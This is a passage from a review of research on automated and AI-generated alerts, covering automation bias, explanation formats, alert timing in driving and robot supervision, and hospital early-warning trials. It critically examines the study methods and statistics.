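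Each reliability group had only six people, so one or two could have had that much influence. Still, the comparison at 90% shows that graded alerts can make people perform worse than the aid they are using, because each person used both formats. It doesn't show how often this would happen among trained screeners, or that high reliability was the cause, since each reliability group had different people. Zhou recommends graded alerts for less reliable aids, but the differences at 70% and 80% weren't significant, so they don't support that advice.

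The results are also uncertain because Zhou analysed only 18 of the 21 students recruited and explains just one exclusion, that of a participant who was less accurate than the aid. Excluding people for that reason makes the human–machine team look better than it was. Nobody did the task without an aid, so Zhou's estimate that people alone would have a d′ of about 2 is an assumption.

Graded alerts also had little chance to help in Zhou's task, because participants had no other work and looked at every image. In the chemical plant, people had other tasks and could use the colours to decide where to spend their time.

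Trust ratings did not show which format was better. Participants used five scales to rate their trust in both formats and in a third version that hid the images it classified as safe. At 70% reliability, the graded version scored highest on three of the scales, although it did not significantly improve detection. At 90%, people preferred the version that hid images. Only one of the 15 comparisons was statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce.

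### Showing an agent's reasoning

A confidence level helps people decide how seriously to take an alert, while an explanation could help them see why an alert is wrong. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two US Army Research Laboratory experiments that tested whether explanations have this effect. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles and watched camera feeds for targets. When an event threatened the route, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested an alternative, which was sometimes wrong. The agent revealed its reasoning at one of three levels of detail.

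Wright and colleagues assessed complacent behaviour by counting how often people accepted wrong suggestions. These commission errors are a sign of automation bias as well as of failure to check. The researchers counted rejections of correct suggestions separately, which matters because an explanation that only made people more suspicious would lead them to accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones.

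In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but further detail that made the situation ambiguous led to more complacency, worse performance and trust that matched the agent's accuracy less well. The ambiguous detail may have given people more to think about without helping them decide, so that accepting the agent's suggestion was the easiest option.

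When participants in the second experiment also had information about the suggested route, the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Wright and colleagues conclude that more information about the situation can offset some of the harm from unclear reasoning. Someone judging a hazard alert may therefore benefit more from access to the sensor data than from a longer account of how the system interpreted it.

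### Explaining security alerts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each used all four while judging simulated alerts with the help of an AI system. The first style showed the system's confidence as a bar, and the second gave its reasons in two or three sentences. The third gave a counterfactual, which is a change that would have altered the system's judgement, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. The fourth showed the confidence bar and let people open the written reasons.

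| Explanation | Correct judgements | Trust (0–100) | Workload (0–100) | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 54 | 38 | 18.4 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 63 | 42 | 16.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 71 | 58 | 21.2 |
| Bar with optional reasons | 82% | 78 | 50 | 19.1 |

The bar with optional reasons ranked first for both accuracy and trust. People were significantly more accurate with it than with the bar alone or written reasons alone, but not significantly more accurate than with counterfactuals. However, each person judged only four alerts with each style, so the gap between 65% and 82% amounts to about 16 judgements out of 96. The experiment also had no condition without an explanation, so it does not show whether explaining alerts is better than not explaining them.

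Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the trust score a measure of "trust calibration". But the score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, and does not show whether the system deserved that trust. Accuracy does not show whether people's trust was justified either, because Rajhans does not separate correct acceptance of the AI's advice from correct rejection. If the advice was usually right, an explanation could raise accuracy just by persuading people to follow it. People changed their first judgement in 23% of cases with the best style and 12% with the confidence bar, but these figures include changes for the worse. Novices also tended to trust written reasons too much.

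### Asking the system questions

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between accepting an AI's correct verdicts and accepting its wrong ones. The researchers asked 57 people with some experience of AI to review 20 verdicts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. Fourteen of the verdicts were correct and six were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts. The second could also explore charts and other explanations on a dashboard, and the third could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations. Participants made one decision before using the interface and another afterwards.

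| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Wrong first decisions corrected when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first decisions kept when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but mostly by making people agree with software that was usually right. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%, almost as high as the chatbot group. When the software was wrong, people with either kind of explanation were more likely to abandon a correct decision. Participants' ratings did not reflect this problem. They rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted it about equally (4.23 against 4.20).

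If each decision was simply to accept or reject the verdict, the first two rows also give a rough estimate of how often people accepted right and wrong verdicts. With the verdict alone, they accepted 76% of correct verdicts and 70% of wrong ones. With the dashboard, they accepted 93% of correct verdicts and still 70% of wrong ones, and with the chatbot, 93% and 80%. By this estimate, the dashboard did no net harm, though it may have led some people to abandon correct decisions while helping others reject wrong verdicts they had first accepted.

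The evidence against the chatbot in particular is weak. Nguyen and colleagues report only tests for overall differences among the three groups, and several test statistics look too large for 57 people. Based on the published averages and spreads, the statistic for keeping right decisions should be about 10 instead of 38, and the one for correcting wrong decisions about 1 instead of 11. The analysis may have counted repeated measurements from the same person as if they came from different people. The overall fall in right decisions kept would probably still be statistically significant after a correction, but the rise in wrong decisions corrected might not. With 19 people per group, the difference between 29% and 11% could also easily be due to chance.

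Nguyen and colleagues suspect fluent answers made the software's verdicts easier to accept without looking at the evidence. They propose requiring people to compare the chatbot's claim with a particular chart before confirming a verdict, at least when the software's confidence is low. If the rule applied only to low-confidence verdicts, it would have missed some dangerous cases in this experiment, because the researchers deliberately included verdicts that were confident and wrong.

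## How do the timing and form of an alert change the response?

An early alert gives a person more time to act, but the system has to base it on weaker evidence, as Wickens and Colcombe noted of aircraft alerts. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second, so a warning one second sooner can give the driver enough time to stop. But a pedestrian at the kerb may not have moved by then, and because most never step out, warning that early would cause more false alarms.

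### Beeps before a road hazard

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, tested mistimed and false warnings in separate experiments. In the first, 46 young drivers watched dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds. Every clip contained a hazard that called for an immediate response, and the drivers pressed a key to report whether it was on the left or the right. Three quick beeps began 0.5 or 0.25 seconds before the first visible sign of the hazard, at the same moment, or 0.1 seconds after it. One clip in five had no beeps, and a separate block of clips had none.

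Beeps sped up correct responses at all four timings, even when they came late. Drivers responded 289 milliseconds after the first sign of the hazard when the beeps started at that moment, and 77 milliseconds after it when the beeps started half a second earlier. The extra half-second of warning brought the response forward by only about a fifth of a second, or 6 metres of travel at 100 km/h. The earliest beeps also reduced accuracy by about 3%, though it stayed above 90%. When beeps were missing from a clip, drivers responded about as fast as they did in the block without beeps.

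Every beep in this experiment signalled a real hazard. In the second experiment, half the clips were harmless, and 48 other drivers had to decide whether there was a hazard at all. Half the clips had beeps, which began at the first visible sign of a hazard if there was one. Beeps and silences were each correct 80% of the time for one group and 50% of the time for the other. Neither group detected hazards significantly faster or more accurately with beeps than without them. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy.

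Drivers were right to ignore the 50% beeps, which carried no information (a d′ of zero). The 80% beeps carried some, but drivers located hazards with about 93% accuracy, so they had little to gain from a less accurate aid except speed. They did not ignore the beeps completely, since they were quicker to report no hazard after a harmless clip if a false beep had sounded.

Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms in a session, regardless of what share of the alerts are false. Their drivers heard at least 20 false alarms, compared with eight or fewer in several simulator studies where compliance held up better. But their second experiment also added clips without hazards. Drivers in the first experiment knew that every clip contained a hazard, so they could respond at the first hint of one, and they took 0.28 seconds. Drivers in the second had to decide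 whether there was a hazard, and took 1.67 seconds on comparable clips. By then they may have seen enough to make the beep redundant. An experiment with harmless clips but no false beeps would show how much of the difference came from false alarms.

A warning that shows where the hazard is may be harder to ignore, whether it is right or wrong. Song and Wolfe describe an earlier experiment in which a visual cue marked the hazard's location. Correct cues made people faster even when only half the cues were correct, but wrong cues made them much less accurate.

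### Early alerts that people put off

People with several things to do may notice an early alert, decide to deal with it later and then forget. In *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (2013), Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues studied this with a simulation in which one person supervised five drones. The operator steered the drones around 18 hazard zones, one of which jumped to a new place every four seconds, and also searched photographs for objects. A hazard zone flashed blue to alert the operator.

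In one version, the zone flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed it. In the other, it flashed later, and only if a model predicted that the operator would not act in time. The model used the time left and eye-tracking data to estimate whether the operator had looked at the threatened drone or been busy with other things. Early alerts led to more errors of memory and planning, in which operators saw the danger, turned to another task and did not return in time. Late alerts led to more errors of perception, in which operators looked too late or not at all.

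The researchers also tested inaccurate alerts on 22 students. Both groups received alerts when the model predicted a failure, but for one group a randomly chosen zone flashed instead of the dangerous one. The group with accurate alerts made fewer errors. In *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014), alerts timed by the model halved the damage to drones compared with no alerts.

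An alert that takes the operator's attention into account could also reduce alert fatigue, because it would not go off for dangers the operator is already dealing with. Many of the drug alerts that doctors override are about dangers they are already managing. But an eye tracker would count a hazard as seen even if the operator had looked at it without noticing it.

### Predicting trouble in a team of robots

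Someone who supervises several robots can help only one at a time. Researchers estimate the largest number that one person can handle, called the fan-out, as

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

The number of robots one person can handle depends on how long a robot can manage alone (neglect time), how long it takes to help it (interaction time), and waiting time, which includes delays before the person notices a problem or gets to it. If a robot can manage alone for 60 seconds and needs 20 seconds of help, one person can handle four robots. If each problem also waits 10 seconds for attention, the number falls to three. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) report that estimates of this number were 36% to 67% lower when they included waiting time. Alerts can shorten the wait, and predicting a problem can let the supervisor start on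 it earlier.

*An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) describes software that predicts problems for people supervising robots at disaster sites where the robots are often out of radio contact. The software converts the supervisor's instructions into a model of what each robot will do in different circumstances. Whenever a robot returns with new information, the software simulates the rest of the mission many times and counts how often something goes wrong, such as one robot failing to meet another. Supervisors choose which problems should trigger an alert. The predictions depend on estimates of how often robots break down and how fast they travel, and these estimates may be poor in an unfamiliar disaster area.

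*Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance* (Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment in which supervisors made faster and better decisions with alerts, and missions went better. The system also suggested new tasks for the robots, so some of the benefit may have come from these suggestions. People who trusted automation more did better with the alerts. That makes sense if the alerts were mostly right, but the same people would probably suffer most from wrong ones.

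Faster responses don't always improve the outcome of a mission. In *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011), operators used several robots to search for disaster victims. Those who received every alarm about robot failures noticed the failures sooner than those who received none. They also noticed victims on camera sooner, although the alarms did not cover victims, but they did not search a larger area or find more victims. *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues) compared automation that was 90% and 50% reliable. Operators resolved more robot failures with the more reliable version, but the more frequent alerts increased their workload.

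Bahodi and colleagues tested whether the value of warnings depends on the number of robots. They analysed data from 21 people, mostly students, who watched three or six simulated robots on a map in sessions of two and a half minutes. Every five seconds a robot strayed from its path. If the person didn't redirect it within six seconds, it either stopped or corrected itself. In half the sessions, an orange icon in a list beside the map marked any robot that had strayed.

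With six robots, warnings reduced the median number of full stops from two to zero, and people responded about 2 seconds sooner. With three robots, people responded about 1 second sooner, but the number of stops did not change significantly. Even with six robots, the warnings added only about 172 points to a score that could reach 9,000, partly because robots often recovered by themselves. The warnings were always correct that a robot had strayed, but some were unnecessary because the robot would have recovered without help.

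The warnings also changed where people looked. More than half the participants said that with warnings, they watched the list and used the map mainly to steer robots back. Some felt they lost their overview of the other robots. Relying on the list did no harm in the experiment, because it showed every stray robot. With a less reliable list, this reliance could have become the kind of complacency seen in the cockpit simulations. Five participants suggested putting the warnings on the map, which might have kept their attention on the robots.

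### Asking for help only when it will be useful

An alert may not help a robot in trouble if the operator can do little about the problem. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, 2026) therefore used 134 simulated missions to train software to predict whether a robot would make progress alone and whether human help would improve matters. They then tested the software with 20 people, mostly novices, who each supervised a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking photographs of objects it had detected.

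Each person completed three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with the learned alerts and one with alerts based on fixed rules. The fixed rules triggered an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
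| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0–100) | 52 | 44 | 39 |

Multiplying the averages gives roughly eight useful alerts and nine that led to nothing per session with fixed rules, compared with seven and four with the learned alerts. An alert that led to nothing was not necessarily false, because the person may have ignored it or given poor directions. Participants trusted the robot about equally in all three conditions and rated the two kinds of alert equally useful, so their opinions would not have revealed the difference in performance.

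It is less clear why the robot explored 14% more ground with the learned alerts than with fixed rules, since the number of useful alerts was no higher. The learned alerts did not have to wait for ten seconds of failure, so they may have come earlier. They also interrupted people less often, so people may have had more attention for choosing a good route. The experiment did not vary timing and frequency separately.

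### An amber alert that discouraged people from acting

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) found that an alert for stuck automated vehicles made people less likely to intervene. The researchers had expected it to help people notice the vehicles. At Coventry University, 24 people watched simulated video feeds from three, five, seven or nine vehicles at a time and decided which ones needed help from a remote driver. The border around each video was green while the vehicle was moving and turned amber once it had been stationary for ten seconds. A timer showed how long it had been stationary, and a text message gave the reason.

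In each 15-minute session, the researchers left out the amber alert for one long stop. Half of these stops were designed to prompt a call for help, and half were harmless delays, such as a passenger getting out. Without the alert, people intervened significantly more often in both cases. The alert, which Bogg and Birrell call a "double-edged sword", therefore prevented some needless interventions but also some that the researchers wanted.

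The researchers suggest that people feel pressure to act when a vehicle is stationary, and that the alert reassures them that the system is aware of the delay. Longer stops did prompt more interventions (a correlation of 0.83). The instructions also help explain the result, because they defined amber as "stopped but probably only temporarily". The researchers intended amber as a warning, but participants had good reason to read it as advice to wait, which was wrong when the vehicle really was stuck.

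The missing alert may have had an effect of its own. The border stayed green, which was supposed to mean the vehicle was moving, so people may have suspected a fault. The stop without an alert was also always the last one for that vehicle, and people may have behaved differently by the end of a session. A fairer test would compare the amber border with a display that never had one.

Text messages had a clearer effect than colours. When a vehicle's message requested help, people intervened 92% of the time, and when there was no request, they left the vehicle alone 94% of the time. Designers who want a particular response may do better to state it in words than to rely on a colour.

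### Feeling a hazard instead of seeing it

Operators who watch screens all day may have more attention to spare for touch than for another visual alert. Wang, Xing and colleagues at Cranfield University tested a vest that vibrates at a point matching the direction of a hazard (*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, 2026). Eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone as up to three other vehicles or drones closed in. They used screens alone, the vest with the screens switched off, or both. A sound marked the start of the danger in every condition.

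After each trial, participants rated their situation awareness and workload. The awareness score adds ratings of how well they understood the situation and how much attention they had available, then subtracts ratings of how demanding it was.

| Average rating | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
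| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Across the two vehicles, awareness ratings were significantly higher with the vest, whether or not the screens were on, while workload did not differ significantly. These ratings do not measure detection, and Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which this questionnaire was more closely related to people's confidence than to what they knew. Participants also pressed a key when they were ready and then reported the number, positions and order of the approaching hazards. These answers could have shown whether the vest improved detection, but the paper gives neither their accuracy nor the response times.

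The experiment also does not show that touch works better than sight, because the vest indicated the direction of every hazard, while people with only screens had to find the hazards themselves across four camera views. An arrow on the screen might have raised their ratings just as much. Wang and colleagues describe no trials in which the vest gave a wrong signal or missed a hazard. Someone who relied on the vest alone could not have noticed such an error, and might have felt just as well informed.

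Evidence on performance gives more support to touch alerts, at least when people's eyes are busy. Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which adding touch to a visual display improved performance, especially under heavy workload. In another, vibration worked better than visual signals for telling drivers who were doing visually demanding tasks to take over from an automated car.

The best vibration pattern may depend on the problem. *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Donmez, Graham and Cummings, 2008) compared two patterns in a pilot experiment with 13 people supervising simulated drones. Continuous vibration led to faster reactions when a drone strayed off course, but vibration that started only when the problem passed a threshold worked better when a drone was going to arrive late.

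## Do AI alerts improve outcomes for hospital patients?

Hospital patients often have abnormal vital signs for hours before their heart stops or they need intensive care. Software can calculate each patient's risk from the hospital's records and alert staff when it rises. But an alert can save a life only if it is correct, gives staff new information, reaches someone who can act, and leads to treatment that works better when given early. The two largest randomised trials both reported lower mortality, but each has weaknesses that leave the size of the benefit in doubt. Most of the other trials had too few deaths to show whether alerts affect mortality.

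### Many alerts, few of them true

A widely used model from Epic, whose medical records software many American hospitals use, predicted sepsis poorly when researchers tested it on patients other than those used to develop it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the test on the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. At the threshold they studied, the model would have given an alert in 18% of stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the alerts were correct.

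These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 17% and a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5, compared with a d′ of 2.56 for the best X-ray aid in Zhou's baggage simulation. With sensitivity that low, changing the alert threshold could not have solved the problem.

Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Local testing has also become more common. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Hospital tested a different Epic model, the Deterioration Index, on 6,232 of its own patients before choosing a threshold. At that threshold, 20% of alerts were true and the model caught 20% of deteriorations 6 to 18 hours ahead. Its PPV was higher than the sepsis model's, but the hospital still relied on staff to notice the other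 80% of deteriorations. More importantly, researchers have run large trials since 2021 to measure patient outcomes, which can't be learned from accuracy tests.

### A coloured icon beside the patient's name

Nurses sometimes sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs clearly show it. They may check the patient every two hours instead of every six, write extra notes or hold back a scheduled drug. The CONCERN system looks for these patterns in the records so that the rest of the team can learn of a nurse's concern. Every hour it gives each patient a green, yellow or red icon, which nurses and doctors see in the patient list when they log in. The icon doesn't interrupt them, and they can click on it to see the reasons for its color.

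*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a year-long test of the display at each of two health systems in the northeastern United States. The researchers randomly chose 37 of 74 hospital units to have the display and left the hospitals' rules for responding to deterioration unchanged. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. In units with the display, 181 of 33,024 patients died (0.55%), compared with 265 of 27,869 in the other units (0.95%). After adjustment for differences between the groups, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the display (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely, which suggests that the icons changed what staff did, and earlier transfer could explain the lower risk of death.

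NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, used the raw death rates to calculate that the display prevented one death for every 250 patients. The raw rates exaggerate the benefit, because 12 of the units without the display were intensive care units, compared with 9 of the units with it, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. The rates would probably have differed even if the display had been useless. The hazard ratio allows for time in intensive care. Reducing a death rate of 0.95% by 36% would prevent about one death for every 300 patients.

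Nature Medicine published the trial in April 2025 and, in 2026, a correction that affected the results for length of stay. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of randomised trials, gives the corrected ratio as 0.96 (0.93 to 0.99), so stays were about 4% shorter with the display. The ratio in the 2024 manuscript was 0.914, or about 9% shorter. The review still describes the risk of death as lower but gives no corrected figure for it. The mortality figures above predate the correction and are therefore provisional.

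The corrected interval for length of stay is more than twice as wide as the original, and the interval for deaths may also have been too narrow. Patients in the same unit are treated by the same staff with the same habits, so 60,893 patients in 74 units provide less information than 60,893 independent patients would. Rossetti and colleagues say they allowed for this, but their interval for deaths is about as narrow as it would be if the 181 and 265 deaths were independent.

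The researchers' method of counting deaths could also favour the display. The analysis stopped at each patient's first adverse event, so a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. Since transfers were more common with the display, this rule may have removed more deaths from that group. The researchers also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any adverse event. If red icons prompted doctors to discuss such orders, this exclusion would have removed more dying patients from the display group. Comparing all deaths in the two groups, including those after a transfer or a do-not-resuscitate order, would show how much these rules matter.

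The researchers originally planned to compare whole units over time, but too many patients moved between units for this to work (Rossetti, 2024, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*). They instead analysed individual patients and assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift.

### A similar display that made no difference

*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested another passive display, on an 85-bed ward for heart patients at the University of Virginia. The display showed how each patient's risk was changing, based partly on continuous monitoring of the heart and breathing. The researchers randomly assigned groups of beds to have the display or not, and the trial covered 10,422 stays. Staff received extensive training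 but, as in the CONCERN trial, no instructions to respond in a particular way.

The predictions were informative, since patients whose risk score spiked stayed in hospital twice as long as others (6.8 days against 3.4). But Keim-Malpass and colleagues found no significant difference in how long patients went without a serious event, such as death, cardiac arrest or emergency transfer to intensive care, in the 21 days after admission.

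Staff did pay attention to the display, but their response damaged the trial. They moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display, and Yin and colleagues report that staff preferred to put patients who seemed sicker in those beds. The analysis excluded patients who moved. If the comparison group lost many of its sickest patients this way, those who remained would have done better than the full group, which could hide a benefit from the display.

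The two systems may also have differed in how much new information they gave staff. Heart patients on continuous monitors already get a lot of attention, and a doctor looking at the monitor may see the same trouble the software detects. CONCERN used information from nurses' behaviour, which a doctor on the same unit might easily not know about.

### Sepsis alerts that ask for a response

The SCREEN trial, which Arabi and colleagues published in JAMA in 2025, tested a more demanding alert at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The alert used a simple rule instead of machine learning. It appeared when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. It prompted nurses and doctors to assess the patient for sepsis and recommended tests and treatments. The alert first ran silently on all wards, and groups of wards then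 switched to visible alerts in random order (a stepped-wedge design).

The table shows what happened to patients who set off an alert, using figures from Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. Some staff acknowledged alerts even in the silent group, probably because patients moved between wards or wards were changing over.

| | Visible alerts (4,299 patients) | Silent alerts (5,394 patients) |
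|---|---|---|
| Nurse acknowledged the alert | 73% | 12% |
| Doctor acknowledged the alert | 72% | 13% |
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14% | 10% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14% | 7% |
| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60% | 50% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 81% | 72% |

The alert changed treatment much less than you might expect from the acknowledgement rates. Six in seven patients with a visible alert went 12 hours without a lactate test, which helps to show how severe sepsis is. Many may not have needed one, because the three warning signs can have causes other than sepsis.

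Among all 60,055 admissions, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days when alerts were visible and 3.1% when they were silent. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The adjustment matters because wards switched from silent to visible alerts in stages between late 2019 and mid-2021, so the visible group included more patients from the COVID-19 pandemic. About 12% of the visible group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5% of the silent group, and the visible group also included more patients with weakened immune systems. Similar death rates in a sicker group would suggest that the alerts helped, but that conclusion depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

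The changes in treatment look small for such a large effect. The trial's estimate was one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths among the 29,442 patients in the visible group. Of these patients, 4,299 set off an alert, so the alerts must have saved about one in 30 of them if the estimate is right. Yet only about nine more patients in every 100 received new antibiotics. If antibiotics explained the whole benefit, they must have saved nearly four in ten of these extra patients. This calculation makes a smaller benefit more plausible, but it doesn't refute the result, because faster treatment and closer observation could also have helped and the treatment figures are not adjusted for differences between the groups.

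Some outcomes got worse. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest rose from 0.6% to 1.0% of patients, new dialysis or similar treatment from 3.6% to 4.5%, and infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, from 0.5% to 0.6%. All three increases remained significant after adjustment. But fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer acquired bacteria resistant to several antibiotics.

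*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested a more targeted alert in a randomised trial of 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Software read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. The alerts reduced deaths from any cause, the trial's primary outcome. A warning from an electrocardiogram could be more useful than one based on vital signs if it detects a risk that doctors can't see at the bedside.

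### Why the pooled result is so uncertain

Yin and colleagues compared three kinds of monitoring with standard care in a network meta-analysis, which can compare treatments even if no trial has tested them against each other. Rule-based systems apply fixed criteria to routine records, as in SCREEN. Predictive models estimate each patient's risk from data. Continuous monitoring uses sensors to track vital signs between nurses' rounds. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths or transfers than with standard care.

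| | Deaths: odds ratio (95% credible interval) | Transfers to intensive care: odds ratio (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based systems | 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30) | 1.20 (0.56 to 2.59) |
| Predictive models | 1.22 (0.61 to 2.31) | 0.95 (0.58 to 1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36 to 1.29) | 0.70 (0.37 to 1.28) |

The estimate of 1.22 is too imprecise to show whether predictive models increase or reduce deaths. If 3% of patients would die under standard care, the interval runs from about 1.9% to 6.7% dying with a predictive model. The estimate comes from only two trials, and the larger is the cardiology trial in which staff moved patients between beds. Yin and colleagues rated their confidence in all these comparisons as very low.

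Yin and colleagues' main analysis of deaths included six trials with 13,716 observations. It left out CONCERN and SCREEN, which together had nearly nine times as many. Yin and colleagues studied monitoring outside intensive care, while CONCERN covered both ordinary and intensive care units. They say that CONCERN's length-of-stay results had no separate estimate for ordinary units. They also did not combine hazard ratios, which CONCERN used for deaths, with odds ratios. SCREEN counted hospital deaths for up to 90 days, whereas the main analysis included only deaths in hospital or within 30 days.

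When Yin and colleagues added SCREEN in a secondary analysis, the odds ratio for rule-based systems became 0.86 (0.53 to 1.41). This interval is much wider than SCREEN's own because the analysis allows for alerts to work in some hospitals and not in others, and two trials of rule-based systems are too few to estimate well how much the effect varies. A hospital faces the same uncertainty about what SCREEN's alert would do for its own patients.

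Yin and colleagues advise hospitals not to choose a system by its type of algorithm, since no trial has compared the three types directly. A model that works in one hospital may fail in another because staff there see its output at a different time or have no clear duty to respond.

### Why answered alerts look better than unanswered ones

Some of the most encouraging results come from comparing patients by whether staff answered their alerts. The best-known example is a study of Johns Hopkins University's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which predicts sepsis. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that hospital deaths were 18.7% lower, after adjustment, among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. The review rates the study at serious risk of bias because staff may respond faster when patients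 are more obviously ill or clearly infected, or when more colleagues are on duty, and each of these also affects survival.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a system flags 600 patients by day, 1% of whom will have a cardiac arrest, and 400 at night, 2.5% of whom will. Staff answer 80% of alerts by day and 20% at night, and answering has no effect on arrests. The arrest rate will still be 1.2% among the 560 patients whose alerts were answered and 2.1% among the other 440, so answering alerts will appear to prevent more than 40% of arrests.

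*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures. At a South Korean hospital in 2023, the DeepCARS system calculated patients' risk of cardiac arrest from four routine vital signs and flagged 2,906 of 35,627 admissions. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of the flagged patients within 24 hours, and 15 of them (1.1%) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 31 of the other 1,497 (2.1%). After adjustment, the risk was 46% lower for patients whose alerts staff had acted on.

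The hospital's rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., and many of the patients with unanswered alerts arrived outside those hours. Patients with unanswered alerts were also two years older on average and had worse scores on admission. Park and colleagues adjusted for age, admission score and day of the week, but not for the time of day or other illnesses. However, patients with answered alerts had slightly worse vital signs when the alert appeared.

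Timing also biases the comparison. A patient whose heart stops an hour after the alert, before anyone has responded, would normally end up in the unanswered group. Patients join the answered group only if they stay well long enough for someone to reach them, so that group looks healthier even if the response does nothing. The same bias affects the finding that patients did far worse when staff took 20 to 24 hours to respond than when they took less than four.

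Only 46 of the 2,906 flagged patients had an arrest on the ward, an apparent PPV of 1.6%. But if staff respond to an alert and prevent an arrest, the alert will look false in the records, so a low PPV can result from effective treatment as well as from a poor detector. A hospital can avoid this ambiguity by measuring the PPV before staff start to see the alerts.

Two later projects avoid sorting patients by whether staff responded. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a study of 164,761 admissions, used the different times at which three smaller South Korean hospitals introduced DeepCARS to estimate its effect. Arrests on the wards fell by 21% (95% confidence interval 4% to 35%) and hospital deaths by 15% (10% to 21%). The fall in arrests is less than half as large as in Park and colleagues' study, though some of the difference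 may come from this study counting all patients instead of only those with alerts. The hospitals did not introduce the system in random order, so other improvements could have contributed to the declines.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a randomised stepped-wedge trial of the same system. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, the company that makes DeepCARS, as did some of those in Park and colleagues' study. These ties make random allocation more important than usual, because it leaves less room for judgement about which patients to compare.

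### Comparing hospitals before and after

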